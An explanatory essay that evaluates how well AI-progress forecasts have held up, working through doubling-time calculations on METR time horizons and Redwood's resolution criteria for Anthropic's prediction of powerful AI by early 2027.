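In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had underestimated that progress, and superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. By his estimate, a good rule would have been to expect whatever leaders predicted for six months ahead to take six to 18 months.

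The AI Forecast Ledger seems to show the opposite. On 4 September 2026, it listed one of five settled predictions as correct. The four misses were one prediction each by Hinton, Altman and Musk, and Amodei's prediction about code.

The choice of claims explains part of the difference. The Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold, while many of Todd's comparisons use numerical forecasts from panels. With only five settled cases, the Ledger's 20% hit rate is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 72%. For its single hit, the Ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but he had committed only to a probability of at least 16%.

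Deadlines also affect which claims get graded. By 2026, a prediction that something dramatic will happen by 2025 can be graded, but a prediction that human-level AI is ten years away is still pending. A list of settled claims can therefore include many failed optimistic forecasts before anyone can grade the cautious ones. The reverse happens when progress is fast, because a dramatic event can prove a sceptical forecast wrong years before its deadline.

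Yes-or-no grading also treats a claim that comes true a day late the same as one that never comes true. The Ledger grades Amodei's prediction about code as a miss. If one counts only Anthropic's code and uses the September 2026 figure, the prediction came true after 18 months, just within Todd's range. Todd describes leaders as slightly early, which is generous here, because taking three times as long as predicted matters a great deal to a company deciding how many programmers to hire.

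The two scorecards measure different things. Three of the Ledger's four misses concern workers or their work. Todd looks mainly at benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where gains were fast. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd also has a stake in the result, because readers of an article he wrote in March 2025 had accused him of believing company leaders' hype.

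### The implied doubling time

Readers can test a numerical claim before its deadline. They need to name the measure, find its current value and recent trend, and calculate how fast progress would have to be. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the implied doubling time is

T = months ÷ log₂(target ÷ current)

Suppose somebody predicts that the longest time horizon will rise from 5 to 160 hours in 12 months. That is a 32-fold increase, or five doublings, which implies a doubling time of 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 months. METR's latest measured doubling time is 3.6 months, so progress would have to be 1.5 times as fast as the trend for the prediction to come true. A prediction of 50 hours, or about 3.3 doublings, would continue the trend.

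Shares can't keep doubling, so logits are a better measure of their growth. If "low single digits" means 3%, Amodei's prediction required a rise of 5.7 logits. By October 2025, a month after the deadline, the share had reached about 50%. That was a rise of 3.5 logits, or about 60% of what the prediction required. In March 2025, this test would mainly have shown that no trend supported the claim, because Claude Code was only a few weeks old.

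### Testing the prediction of powerful AI

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is harder to assess because it doesn't include a probability. Anthropic defined powerful AI as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, uses all the digital tools a human worker has, and works alone on tasks that can take weeks. In the March 2025 talk, Amodei expected similar systems in two to four years, with "maybe 70 or 80 percent confidence", so early 2027 was the start of his range.

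In November 2025 Redwood proposed resolution criteria. It would consider the prediction clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of the following: fully automate AI research, automate the remote part of scientific research at a typical company in most fields, or do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. It then worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to earlier milestones, by compressing the timeline of AI 2027:

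| Date | Tasks that AI usually completes, by the time an engineer needs | Speed-up of research engineers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day | 1.8 times |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times |
| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 times |
| December 2026 | Full automation of research engineering | – |

Going from one working day (8 hours) to two weeks (80 hours) in three months implies a doubling time of 0.9 months. Redwood gave the prediction a 6% chance, mainly because this was much faster than any trend.

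The first milestone was nearly on time. Redwood assumed that time horizons on a company's own engineering work are half those METR measures. Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours therefore corresponds to at least one working day, and Anthropic's researchers were already using the model in March 2026. After that, progress fell behind the timeline. The conversion from the Epoch index gives a horizon of about 65 hours in November, or 33 hours on internal work, which is less than half of the June milestone of two weeks' work.

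There is no agreed time horizon for powerful AI, but suppose it must complete tasks that take an engineer 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The horizon would have to double almost five more times from the current estimate of 33 hours. That would require a doubling time of about one month to get there by the end of March 2027, or about 1.6 months to get there by July. If the current horizon is actually twice as long, the required doubling times become 1.2 and 2.0 months. All of these are much shorter than the trend's 3.6 months, so the prediction still depends on a sharp break from the trend.

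### When a break from the trend is plausible

A forecaster can justify predicting a break from a trend by naming a cause that the trend doesn't already include, estimating its size, and saying what early sign would reveal it. Redwood considered several possible causes, including a major algorithmic breakthrough, which it thought happened about once a decade. At that rate, the chance of one in the 16 months to March 2027 was about 12%, and the breakthrough would also have had to be large enough and take effect in time. Redwood also considered whether time horizons might naturally grow faster than exponentially, but noted that almost all of the acceleration would have had to arrive within the next two doublings.

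The strongest candidate now is AI that speeds up AI research. Redwood expected a large effect only at a higher level of capability, but METR has since estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled after October 2025. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said in November 2026 that it was close to a threshold beyond which progress would be drastically faster.

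This evidence makes the prediction more plausible than it was a year ago, but METR's doubling time of 3.6 months probably already includes some of that acceleration. The July deadline is realistic only if progress doubles in speed again almost immediately, cutting the doubling time to 1.8 months. If that happens, it should be visible in new models by early spring, well before anyone has to decide whether AI research is fully automated.

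People who predict a slowdown should meet the same standard. Anthropic lists possible causes, including shortages of chips or electricity and the chance that good research judgment doesn't come from more data and computing power. It considers a stall unlikely because none of its measures has levelled off so far. A sceptic could name one of these causes and predict, for example, that the doubling time will be longer than seven months by the end of 2027.
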